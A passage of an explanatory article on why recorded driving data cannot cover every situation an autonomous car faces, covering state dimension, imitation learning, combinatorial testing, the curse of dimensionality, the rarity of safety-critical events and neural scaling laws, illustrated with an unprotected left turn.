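# High-dimensional state spaces in autonomous driving: why training data cannot cover every situation, and what human input adds

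## How a driving system is trained and what it has to take into account

An automated driving system is a combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in traffic. Engineers long built such systems as a chain of separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movements, planning a path and controlling the car. Many current systems replace part or all of that chain with neural networks, which learn how to drive from recorded examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers call this end-to-end driving when one trainable system handles every step from sensor data to driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) traces the approach back to ALVINN and NVIDIA's later DAVE-2, early demonstrations that a network could replace the rules.

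Recorded examples cannot cover every situation a driving system may face. The right move at any moment depends on the road, the weather, the signals and everyone nearby, and no collection of recordings contains every combination of these. Engineers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect the gaps to hardly matter once there is enough recorded driving. Others build structure into the system and simulate the missing cases, or have people correct or rate its driving.

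### One left turn

A car waits at a green light to turn left, in a country that drives on the right. There is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority, which makes this an "unprotected" left turn. Three cars are coming the other way, followed by a cyclist near the curb. A pedestrian has just stepped into the crosswalk on the street the car will turn into.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe 21 driving tasks and give this one the heaviest safety load of all. The car has to judge a gap in traffic, keep clear of people on foot and on bicycles, and hold its own motion stable through a curve, all within a few seconds. (The ranking is the engineering judgment of three people at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, not a measurement.) They sort driving conditions into six layers, a scheme from the research project PEGASUS, and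 the left turn draws on every one:

| Layer | What it contributes to this left turn |
|---|---|
| Road geometry | Lanes to cross, tightness of the turn, width of the lane beyond |
| Road furniture and rules | Signal phase, seconds left on green, who has right of way |
| Temporary changes | Cones or a parked truck in the lane beyond |
| Moving objects | Position, speed and heading of the three cars, the cyclist and the pedestrian |
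| Environment | Rain, darkness, glare, grip of the road surface |
| Digital information | Map data, any signal timing sent by radio |

The factors in the table interact. A gap that is long enough on a clear afternoon may be too short at night in the rain, so Shinde and colleagues raise the required gap when visibility is poor. The software therefore has to respond to the combination of factors, and each added factor multiplies the number of possible combinations.

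### State, observation and dimension

The *state* is everything about the car and the scene at one moment that affects which decision is right. Here it includes the speed of each oncoming car, the color of the traffic light and how wet the asphalt is. It also includes facts that no instrument can measure, such as whether the driver of the first oncoming car intends to slow down and let the turning car through.

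The *observation* is the part of the state that the car's sensors and maps deliver, and it differs between makes of car. A Waymo and a Tesla at the same intersection at the same moment have different observations of the same state. The sixth-generation hardware that Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, presented in February includes 17-megapixel cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser beams) and microphones that can often locate a siren before the vehicle comes into view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company also treats its detailed maps as one more input alongside the sensors. Tesla relies on cameras. In his talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's head of AI, described a single network that takes in video, the route and the car's own motion.

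A driving system cannot observe everything it has to take into account. When a car is turning across oncoming traffic, for example, a truck in the opposite turning lane can block its view of the cars behind the truck. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyzes a case of this kind and finds that even at 4.5 meters per second (10 mph), and even with an evasive maneuver, the turning car cannot guarantee safety against a worst-case oncoming car that it has not yet detected.

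A driving system cannot directly observe what other drivers intend. *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Shu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the left turn as a "partially observable" decision problem, in which the planner must act while uncertain what the oncoming drivers intend. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) actively reduces this uncertainty by moving in ways that prompt a reaction, which reveals whether the other driver will yield. In a small test of 20 simulated left turns, it had no collisions and got stuck once. One comparison planner never resolved the uncertainty and ended in deadlock, and another waited unnecessarily.

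The *dimension* of a state is the number of separate quantities needed to describe it, and the state space is the set of all states that could occur. Driving has a high-dimensional state space because many quantities are relevant. The exact number depends on how the engineers represent the scene.

### How Waymo writes a scene down

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, give an unusually exact account of one such format. Their models at Waymo do not work from images. They receive a summary that the car's perception software has already extracted:

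- for each road user, a history of position (in three coordinates), heading, velocity and the size of the box that encloses it;
- for the road, a set of short line segments with endpoints, direction and type;
- for each traffic light, its position, its state over time and how confident the software is of that reading.

The left turn involves six road users, including the car itself. If velocity counts as two numbers, describing each road user takes nine, so describing all six at a single instant takes 54. At ten snapshots a second, five seconds of history take 2,700 numbers, not including road lines and traffic lights.

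Those numbers are far from independent. A car's length does not change, and its current position follows closely from its position and velocity a tenth of a second ago. The relevant number for learning is the *effective dimension*, the smaller number of quantities along which real driving situations vary in ways that matter. It is certainly well below the raw count, but it is much harder to say how far below, and a good part of the argument over data depends on the answer.

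Waymo's models are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and they process their input as tokens, small units that the network represents as lists of numbers. Each example supplies 673 context tokens covering five seconds of the past. From these the model predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users, as 176 motion tokens. That works out at 22 per road user, or one every half-second. A motion token stands for a small displacement over the ground, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model draws its next word. If S is the scene and aₜᵐ the movement of road user m at step t, the model assigns a joint future the probability

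p(future | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | all movements before step t, S).

Within each step, the model treats road users as independent, but its predictions for the next step take into account what all the others have just done. If the first oncoming car brakes at step three of a sampled future, the turning car can start to move at step four. To turn this predictor into a planner, the Waymo team briefly trained it with a rough route as an extra input and had it output only the self-driving car's path.

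The format also omits details such as a blinking turn signal or a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that losing information from the perception system in this way may be one reason their models' error seemed to approach a lower limit.

Images keep such details but consist of far more numbers. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a driving model 18 images per decision, taken at nine moments by each of two cameras. Each image was 320 by 512 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so the model's input was about 8.8 million numbers. A standard encoder reduced them to 2,880 tokens. When the researchers trained an encoder to compress the same images into 900 tokens, the model's best planned paths were about 5 percent closer to what the human drivers had done, which suggests that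 much of the input was repetition.

Tesla's figures are even larger. Elluswamy estimated that thirty seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, together with the other inputs, comes to around two billion tokens. The network must turn these into roughly two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. Elluswamy called this the "curse of dimensionality". With so many inputs, the network can learn patterns that match the right steering in the training data only by coincidence and do not hold on the road.

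### Imitation first, refinement afterwards

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into a planned path or a control command. A *trajectory* is a vehicle's planned or driven path over a few seconds. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that also writes out reasons for its decisions, a trajectory is a list of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with two coordinates and a heading. For the left turn, the first 20 points might all be at the stop line, and the rest might curve through the gap behind the third car.

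Training normally begins with *imitation learning*, in which the policy learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard form. The developers collect N pairs, each consisting of an observation oᵢ and the driver's actual response yᵢ, and adjust the policy π to make the average mismatch L as small as possible:

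minimize (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)).

L can be the distance between the planned path and the driven one. For models that output tokens, it is usually the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what the human did. In Waymo's scaling study, the humans were safety drivers driving the company's own cars. The team cut their driving into 30-second segments and slid a window along each one in steps of 1.5 seconds. This produced 541 million training examples from 59.8 million segments, or about nine per segment. The number of examples somewhat overstates the variety in the data, since nine overlapping views of one left turn differ much less than nine separate left turns would.

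A policy can score well on this measure and still drive badly. Two planned paths may lie equally far from the recorded one, the survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues points out, while one of them brakes hard for no reason and the other is smooth. Hence a second stage, *post-training*, which covers any refinement of a policy after its first training on recorded driving. The survey divides the methods into four families:

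- In distillation, a stronger teacher model supplies the action to copy, preferably in situations that the policy got itself into.
- Preference-based alignment uses preference pairs: two candidate trajectories for the same scene, one marked as better, such as waiting for the pedestrian over nosing into the crosswalk.
- Reinforcement learning lets the policy try things out and gives a numerical reward for good outcomes, such as completing the turn without a collision or a jolt.
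- Test-time refinement leaves the policy unchanged and has a separate scorer pick the best of several candidate trajectories while the car is driving, which helps only if there is a good one among them.

Working systems combine these methods. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on demonstrations and written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large teacher models that train smaller ones for the car, reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate onboard layer that verifies each trajectory. Waymo also reports that it once relied heavily on human driving to train the system, but that its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in that manual data.

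### Tests and failures

An *open-loop test* compares the policy's plan with what a human driver did, without letting the plan affect what happens next. For example, a tester might replay a recorded left turn and measure how far the planned path strays from the driven one. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. A *closed-loop test* lets the policy drive, on the road or in simulation, so its actions affect what happens next. If the car edges out too early in simulation, the oncoming car brakes or hits it. In Baniodeh and colleagues' closed-loop simulation, the model generated 128 candidate trajectories at each step. The software chose one, executed its first tenth of a second and repeated the process. A 30-second scenario therefore contains 300 decisions, each made in a situation that the earlier ones helped create.

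Some popular benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In the first version of NAVSIM, for example, the policy plans once from a recorded scene, and the benchmark then simulates that plan for a few seconds among traffic that does not react. The type of test matters when interpreting a paper's reported score. Elluswamy warned that a model trained on plenty of human driving can look excellent in open-loop tests and still drive poorly.

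One cause is *covariate shift*, the gap between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches through its own driving. A car that drifts slightly off center in its lane has a view of the road that careful human drivers seldom recorded, so its next correction is a little worse, and it drifts further. Xu and colleagues list this among the structural limits of imitation learning, along with the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes around it. Elluswamy showed a Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road.

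When the software fails, the person in the driver's seat may take control from the automated system, which is called a *takeover*. Left turns led to many takeovers in an earlier generation of Tesla's software. Researchers collected accounts from users of the test version of Full Self-Driving for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023). One driver, whose foot was already over the brake, described the car letting a good gap go by and then suddenly starting to move as three cars came toward it.

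That car was in *supervised operation*, which is automated driving with a human responsible for stepping in. The Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars that Waymo was running in July with a specialist on board were also supervised (Waymo, 2026). *Driverless operation* is automated driving with no human driver. Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026. If the software misjudges a left turn in supervised operation, the human can brake and the error can end as an entry in a log. With no human driver, the same error can cause a collision unless the software or the driver of the other car recovers in time.

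## Why recorded driving cannot cover every situation

Three arguments support the claim that no collection of recordings can prepare a driving policy for every situation. First, there are more combinations of conditions than stretches of road that anyone could record. Second, the data needed to learn an unknown rule can grow exponentially with the number of variables the rule depends on. Third, dangerous situations are so rare among uneventful examples that they can have almost no effect on a network's training. All three arguments are mathematically sound, but each rests on assumptions, some of which fit real driving poorly.

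### Counting the combinations

Suppose that twenty factors describe a driving situation and that each can take five values. The weather might be clear, overcast, rainy, foggy or snowy, and the nearest oncoming car might be in one of five distance bands. The signal phase, the road surface and the positions of pedestrians would get five values each as well. That makes

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

combinations, or about 95 trillion.

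Suppose a fleet has recorded ten billion miles, roughly fifty times what Waymo's robotaxis had covered without a driver by August 2026. At one situation every ten meters, those miles contain about 1.6 × 10¹² situations. Even if no two were alike, they would include less than 2 percent of the combinations. The real share would be far smaller, because most driving repeats earlier driving on the same roads in the same weather.

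The 2 percent depends heavily on the choice of five values per factor. With four values, there are 1.1 × 10¹² combinations, and the fleet has in principle driven enough to meet all of them. With six, there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and the share drops below 0.05 percent. The roads are the same in all three calculations, so the figure mostly reflects how finely the factors are divided. Comparing how combinations and driving distance grow is more reliable. Each additional five-valued factor multiplies the number of combinations by five, so the fleet would have to drive five times as far to cover the same share.

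Developers can shrink the table by limiting where and when the car drives. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A robotaxi service that stops running when it snows removes every combination with snow, a fifth of the total in this example. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and proposes instead that tests cover the domain's essential scenarios.

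People learn to drive after seeing only a tiny fraction of the situations in the table. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) puts a learner's training at typically less than a hundred hours. A hundred hours at 30 mph covers 3,000 miles, or about 480,000 ten-meter situations, which is some five billionths of the table. People can therefore handle combinations they have never seen, although they start their first lesson with years of knowledge about how objects and other people move. The count rules out a lookup table with an entry for every case, but a policy that learns general rules can manage with far fewer cases. How many fewer depends largely on how many factors interact in any one decision.

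### Covering pairs and triples

Software testers have long faced the same explosion of cases, and they handle it with combinatorial testing. They cover every combination of values within every group of t factors, where t is small, rather than every combination across all factors. This is called t-way coverage, or pairwise testing when t = 2.

The twenty factors above produce far fewer combinations when taken only two or three at a time. There are 190 ways to pick two factors, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 pairs. There are 1,140 ways to pick three, each with 125 combinations, which makes 142,500 triples. The ten-billion-mile fleet has about eleven million recorded situations for every triple.

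Carefully chosen scenes go further still, since a single scene fixes all twenty factors and therefore contains 1,140 triples at once. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give figures for a system of exactly this size, which supply the middle rows of the last column here:

| Coverage wanted | Combinations to cover | Tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,750 | At least 25 |
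| Every triple | 142,500 | 444 |
| Every group of four | 3,028,125 | 3,019 |
| All twenty factors at once | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10¹³ |

The number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination of n factors with v values each generally grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, so adding factors increases it slowly. Going from 20 factors to 30 raises the four-way test set from 3,019 to 3,749, whereas the full table of combinations grows almost ten-million-fold.

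Testing every combination of values for any three factors is enough if no failure requires more than three factors. For ordinary software this is close to true. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states an "interaction rule" that most failures come from one factor or from two together, and progressively fewer from three or more. In a NASA database application, single values triggered 67 percent of the failures. Adding pairs brought the total to 93 percent, and adding triples to 98 percent. None of the four applications compared in the guide had a failure that needed more than six factors.

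According to the guide, testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs, or more. In the 2008 article, Kuhn and colleagues describe 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with deliberately planted faults. Pairwise testing found 53 percent of the faults, and finding all of them required covering groups of up to five.

All of this evidence concerns conventional code, where a failure typically depends on a few nested conditions. The guide's example is a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A neural network combines thousands of inputs, and its design does not limit how many of them can jointly change a decision. The evidence for driving is thinner and mixed. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page last updated in June 2026, cites experiments by Klück and colleagues (2023) on automated driving functions. Tests that covered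 every triple found all the types of fault, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. But the same page attributes a fatal crash of a car in automated mode to a rare combination of four factors, which a test set covering every triple could still miss: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

Combinatorial testing also requires testers to divide continuous quantities into a few values and to know the right outcome of each test, which are both difficult in traffic. If one value covers all gaps between four and six seconds, a gap slightly too short for a left turn is treated the same as one that is comfortably long. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relays a related criticism, that these methods offer no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful. Developers of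 driving tests still use them. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving, combines coverage of single categories with coverage of selected pairs, such as interaction type and risk level, because failures often arise from a combination of context and behavior.

Training requires more repetition than testing. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a conventional fault shows up every time its trigger occurs, so tests need to include the trigger only once. A learning system adjusts through repetition and may learn hardly anything from a combination that appears once. So 444 well-chosen scenes could be adequate for testing a driving system but nearly useless for training it. Lanus and colleagues therefore measured how often combinations appear in training data, as well as whether they appear. In a pilot study with classical learning algorithms on one open dataset, uneven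 frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always correct the effect.

Developers can also compare what a system meets in use with what it met in training. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this. If S is the set of t-way combinations in the training data and O is the set that turns up in operation, then

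gap = (number of combinations in O but not in S) / (number of combinations in O).

The gap ranges from 0, when the training data contained every combination the system has encountered, to 1, when it contained none. A policy trained in Phoenix might have a gap near 0 on an ordinary day there and a much larger gap in its first Denver snowstorm.

Recordings capture combinations of conditions by chance, which is an inefficient way to fill such gaps. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues' tool covered every combination of values for any three factors in 151 tests, while random generation took about 914. Chance is far less efficient on the road, because some values are rarer than others. Suppose that several independent factors each take some awkward value in one situation out of a thousand. Three such values coincide once in a billion situations, or about every six million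 miles, so the ten-billion-mile fleet has about 1,600 examples of each such combination. Four coincide about once every six billion miles, so the fleet has one or two examples of each.

### The curse of dimensionality

Distances and speeds vary continuously. Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, faced the problem with continuous variables in the 1950s. Dynamic programming finds the best decision for every state by calculating how good each state is, so in its simplest form it stores a number for every state. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, quotes the preface of a 1956 report in which Bellman called the solution "quite definitely not routine when the number of variables is large". Bellman grouped the difficulties "under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'".

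Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) note in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that a table with M values for each of N variables has M^N entries. With 100 values for each of three variables, the table has a million entries, more than the computers of the time could hold in fast memory.

The same calculation applies to a driving scene. If each of d quantities is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and divided into intervals of width e, the grid has (1/e)^d cells. Ten road users with four quantities each (two coordinates, a speed and a heading) give d = 40. Dividing every range into tenths produces 10⁴⁰ cells. Dividing every range in half produces only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, so ten billion miles would supply between one and two situations per cell. But those cells would be too coarse to be useful, since they would distinguish only the near half of the road from the far half and slow cars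 from fast ones.

A policy does not need an example in every cell if it can infer the right action from nearby examples. How well this works depends on what the engineers can assume about the right action. Suppose they know only that it varies gradually, so that if no quantity in the situation changes by more than h, the right action changes by at most h. Mathematicians call a function with this property Lipschitz, which is a weak form of smoothness.

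Place one example at the center of each cell. In every quantity, any new situation in that cell is then within e/2 of the example, so copying the example's action gives an error of at most e/2. Since the number of examples is n = (1/e)^d, the width e equals n^(−1/d), and

largest error = ½ n^(−1/d).

No method can improve on this without further assumptions. A function can be zero at every example and rise to e/2 at the points farthest from them. Its negative is also zero at every example but falls to −e/2 at those points. Any method receives identical data for the two functions, so it gives the same answer for both and must be wrong by at least e/2 on one of them. In *Approximation of Functions*, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) call this kind of quantity the minimal worst-case error, meaning the best method's largest error over all functions that satisfy the assumptions.

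To halve the error in a state space with d dimensions, engineers need 2^d times as many examples. That is twice as many in one dimension, 1,024 times as many in ten, and about 1.1 trillion times as many in forty.

Even the average of such a function over the whole space is hard to estimate with guaranteed accuracy. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) gives an exact result by Sukharev for n samples on a regular grid in d dimensions, where the smallest possible worst-case error is d/(2d + 2) times n^(−1/d). For d = 40, that is 0.49 with a single sample and 0.24 with 1.1 trillion. Random sampling avoids this problem if a high probability of being close is good enough, because its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whatever the dimension. Crash statistics can therefore be informative about a fleet whose data covers almost none of the state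 space.

### What the worst case assumes

The n^(−1/d) rate is a worst case that assumes no structure in driving situations beyond gradual change. The functions that produce it have bumps exactly where there is no recorded data. Traffic follows lanes, signals and the laws of motion, so one left turn provides information about the next.

Greater smoothness would reduce the amount of data needed. For numerical integration, *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) cites a theorem by Bakhvalov that the error falls as n^(−k/d) if the function has k orders of smoothness, meaning roughly that its first k derivatives stay within fixed limits. With d = 40 and k = 4, halving the error takes about a thousand times the data instead of a trillion times. But the right action in traffic sometimes changes abruptly. It switches from going to waiting when the gap falls below some length,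 and even the Lipschitz assumption fails at that point.

Even if each of the forty quantities matters only a little, that alone does not help much. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) shows that, roughly, the curse persists unless the function's steepest slope shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of quantities, d, grows. The longest diagonal of a d-dimensional unit cube is √d, so a function with such a small slope hardly changes across the whole cube. A driving rule with that property would give almost the same answer in every situation.

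It helps far more if only a few quantities interact at a time. Bellman and Dreyfus replaced their tables with polynomials, which are sums of products of the variables. A table for five variables with 100 values each has ten billion entries, whereas a fifth-degree polynomial in five variables has 252 coefficients. For forty variables, the table has 10⁸⁰ entries and the polynomial has 1.2 million coefficients. No term in a fifth-degree polynomial involves more than five variables, so using one relies on much the same assumption as five-way combinatorial testing. If that assumption is wrong and the true rule is nothing like such a polynomial, more data will not make the polynomial fit.

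The forty quantities may also move together, as cars in a queue do, which would make the effective dimension much lower than forty. If it were five, halving the error would take 32 times the data, which a large fleet can collect.

High dimension also has advantages, which Donoho (2000) calls its "blessings" in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*. One is that a quantity depending slightly on each of many independent factors stays close to its average nearly all the time. A policy may therefore be accurate in nearly all the situations it meets, even though nobody can guarantee its accuracy everywhere.

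The exceptions are likely to involve extremes, and extremes are common in high dimensions. Ellis calculates how thin a shell at the surface of a high-dimensional cube can be and still contain half the cube's volume. If forty independent, evenly spread quantities describe a situation, the shell's thickness is less than 1 percent of the cube's width. About half of all situations therefore have at least one quantity within 1 percent of either end of its range. The quantities in real traffic are neither independent nor evenly spread, but the geometry helps explain why a scene that is ordinary in nearly every respect can still be new in one of them.

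### The curse of rarity

Counting cells gives every situation equal weight, although most miles contain nothing that could cause a crash. Liu and Feng argue that the main problem is that safety-critical events are rare in a space with many variables, so most of the available data contains very little information about them. In their view, it matters little whether the distribution of events has a long tail in the statistical sense.

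Their theorem concerns the gradient, the quantity that drives the training of a neural network. For each example, the training software calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the objective, a score that training tries to maximize. It then adjusts the parameters according to the average over a batch of examples. If Yᵢ is the gradient from example i, the usual estimate from n examples is

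μ̃ = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ,

which approximates μ, the true average gradient over all driving.

Liu and Feng divide the examples into safety-critical ones, which occur with probability p, and ordinary ones. They compare the usual estimate with a filtered estimate that sets every ordinary example's contribution to zero:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ Iᵢ, where Iᵢ is 1 if example i is critical and 0 if it is ordinary.

The comparison rests on two conditions:

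- **No ordinary signal:** the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out, so that E[Y(1 − I)] = 0, where E denotes the average over all driving.
- **Equal size:** for each parameter, the squared gradient is as large on average for critical examples as for all examples, so that E[Y²I] = p E[Y²].

Under the no-signal condition, both estimates are correct on average. They differ in variance, which measures how much an estimate scatters from batch to batch. With r = −log₁₀ p as the rarity of critical events, the theorem is

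Var(μ̃) ≥ 10ʳ Var(μ̂).

Without the common factor 1/n, the filtered estimate has variance E[Y²I] − μ², which equals p E[Y²] − μ² by the equal-size condition. Because p is at most 1, this is at most p(E[Y²] − μ²), which is p times the variance of the usual estimate. Dividing by p gives the theorem, since 1/p = 10ʳ.

If one example in a million is critical (r = 6), the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one. Its typical error, the square root of the variance, is at least a thousand times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so the usual estimate would need batches at least a million times as large to match the filtered one.

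Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity r, which is correct because r is a logarithm. When an event becomes ten times rarer, r rises by one and the ratio rises tenfold, so the ratio is one over the event's probability p. Liu and Feng (2022) wrote it that way in a longer preprint of the same title. Growth in proportion to 1/p is much milder than the curse of dimensionality, where each additional quantity multiplies the data requirement. The two compound when danger requires several unlikely conditions at once. If k independent conditions each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, then r = 3k, and the ratio is exponential in k.

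The ratio in the theorem grows as critical events become rarer because the filtered estimate's variance shrinks, not because ordinary training gets noisier. If gradients have a fixed typical size, the usual estimate's variance hardly depends on p. (Liu and Feng remark that rarity should not affect the filtered variance significantly, which is hard to reconcile with their own equal-size condition.) Rarity harms ordinary training by weakening the signal, a point also made in the preprint. Only critical examples contribute to μ, so μ shrinks in proportion to p while the noise stays the same. If the critical examples pull in broadly the same direction, reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes on the order of 1/p² examples with the usual estimate and 1/p with the filtered one. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is a trillion examples against a million.

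Liu and Feng say that they adopted the no-signal condition to keep the analysis clean and that it need not hold strictly in practice, because a contribution near zero, much smaller than that of the critical data, has a similar effect. Their example is a special task in which a network learns to steer simulated background cars into dangerous maneuvers to test a self-driving car. Uneventful stretches of driving usually contain no information about how to do that.

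A driving policy is different, at least early in its training. It learns to recognize lanes, pedestrians and braking cars from ordinary miles, and it needs the same knowledge in an emergency. The no-signal condition becomes plausible later, once the policy has little left to learn from ordinary driving. But Liu and Feng defend the equal-size condition mainly for the beginning of training, when random starting parameters make all gradients similarly uncertain. Later, the policy makes its worst mistakes on critical examples, so their gradients should be larger. If they are a hundred times as large as ordinary ones, the ratio for r = 6 falls from a million to about a hundred. The two conditions therefore fit different phases of training, and the million is better read as a sign of how bad the problem can get than as a measurement.

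The value of r also depends on how long each example is and which events count as critical. Average US drivers crash about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, according to the preprint, so r is about 5.7 if each example covers a mile. If each example covers ten meters and each crash falls within one example, r is about 7.9. Liu and Feng consider crashes alone too narrow a definition of critical events, because a policy also has to learn from near misses. Including near misses lowers r. However, much of a crash recording may be uneventful until someone makes a dangerous move, and that part is not critical data.

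As a driving policy becomes safer, it gets into fewer critical situations, so its own driving provides fewer examples of them to learn from.

Liu and Feng argue that the standard remedies for uneven data, such as showing rare classes more often during training, generating extra examples and modifying the network, will not be enough. They say these remedies usually cope with imbalances below 10³, meaning fewer than a thousand common examples for each rare one, while the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds 10⁶. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the lower one comes from a survey of research on imbalanced classes, while the source cited for the higher one is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study of how many miles it would take to demonstrate a self-driving car's reliability. Crashes may be a million times rarer than uneventful miles, but that doesn't mean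 pedestrians are a million times rarer than cars, and a perception system can learn what a pedestrian looks like from crossings where nothing went wrong.

Rare events can still be numerous in a very large dataset. At the preprint's crash rate, ten billion miles would contain about 19,000 crashes, along with the near misses. Liu and Feng propose training on rare events alone as one remedy, and they try this for safety testing with their dense reinforcement learning. The right moments are hard to find because what counts as critical depends on the task. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's proposal to pick out events of interest by comparing what the software would have done with what the human driver did, but they found no details of it in the literature.

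## The case that enough driving data will do

Engineers who trust in data can accept that no fleet will ever record most of the possible combinations. They argue that traffic produces only a small part of those combinations, and that a network does not need a recording of every situation it has to handle. A policy trained on cyclists on dry roads and braking cars on wet ones has learned most of what it needs for a cyclist on a wet road. The recordings only have to lie close enough together in the part of the state space where driving takes place. The amount of data needed depends on the effective dimension of driving.

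### How small the effective dimension could be

Ten road users with four quantities each gave forty dimensions in the earlier calculation, but in traffic few of the forty vary independently. When six cars queue at a red light, the lane fixes their headings and sideways positions, and each driver matches the speed of the car in front. Twenty-four numbers describe the queue, but its speed and the gaps between the cars contain nearly all the information a policy needs. Other quantities vary freely but don't affect the right decision. For a car waiting to turn left, that decision depends on when the nearest oncoming car will arrive, not on the make of that car or the shop fronts behind it.

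If engineers divide each quantity that matters into tenths, an effective dimension of five gives 100,000 cells, and the ten-billion-mile fleet's 1.6 trillion recorded situations average 16 million per cell. With ten dimensions there are ten billion cells and an average of 160 situations in each. At twelve the average falls below two, and at twenty almost every cell is empty. Real driving is less even than these averages, with millions of situations in some cells and hardly any in others. Still, a fairly small change in the effective dimension can determine whether the same fleet has ample data or almost none.

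### What scaling theories predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation spent on training. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive such a law from geometry. They assume that a trained network maps its input onto a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input has. A network with N adjustable parameters can cut a d-dimensional surface into roughly N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and fit a straight-line approximation to the right answer within each region. If the right answer varies smoothly, the approximation misses it by an amount proportional to the square of the region's width. The usual measure of error squares the miss again, so

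loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

Here d is the dimension of the surface, and the number of pixels in the input does not enter the formula.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues extend the argument to the number of training examples, D. The distance from a new situation to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), where d is the effective dimension. If the right answer varies gradually, the loss shrinks at least that fast. This is the worst-case rate from the grid argument, with the effective dimension replacing the raw one. If the right answer varies smoothly and the network interpolates well between examples, they expect the loss to fall at least as fast as D^(−4/d).

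Since that loss is a squared error, halving the typical error means cutting the loss to a quarter. This takes 2^(d/2) times as much data, compared with 2^d in the worst case:

| Effective dimension | Data needed to halve the error if the right answer only varies gradually | Data needed if it varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times as much | About 6 times as much |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 32 times as much |
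| 40 | 1.1 trillion times as much | About a million times as much |

Under the smoothness assumption, collecting ten times as much data cuts the typical error by 60 percent with five dimensions, 37 percent with ten and 11 percent with forty.

The effective dimension can be even smaller when a task splits into separate parts. Sharma and Kaplan argue that if the total loss is a sum of losses that depend on different quantities, a network can learn each part separately, and the part with the most dimensions determines how quickly the total loss falls. They confirmed this with small artificial problems. A task with forty quantities in four independent groups of ten would then have an effective dimension of ten. Some of driving separates this way, since keeping to the lane has little to do with reading a speed limit sign. A left turn does not, because the driver needs a gap in oncoming traffic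 and a clear crosswalk at the same time.

The formula works well on problems designed to test it. Sharma and Kaplan used a random "teacher" network to compute answers from between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of different sizes to reproduce them. The dimension implied by the students' rate of improvement closely matched a separate measurement, which compared each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. On a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbor is at least twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, or one in 32 for five dimensions and one in 1,024 for ten.

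On real data the match is looser. The rate at which language models improve implies about 53 dimensions, but the neighbor method gave at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, which sets only a minimum rate of improvement, but a minimum doesn't much help a developer decide how much data to collect. Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" for image classifiers on standard datasets.

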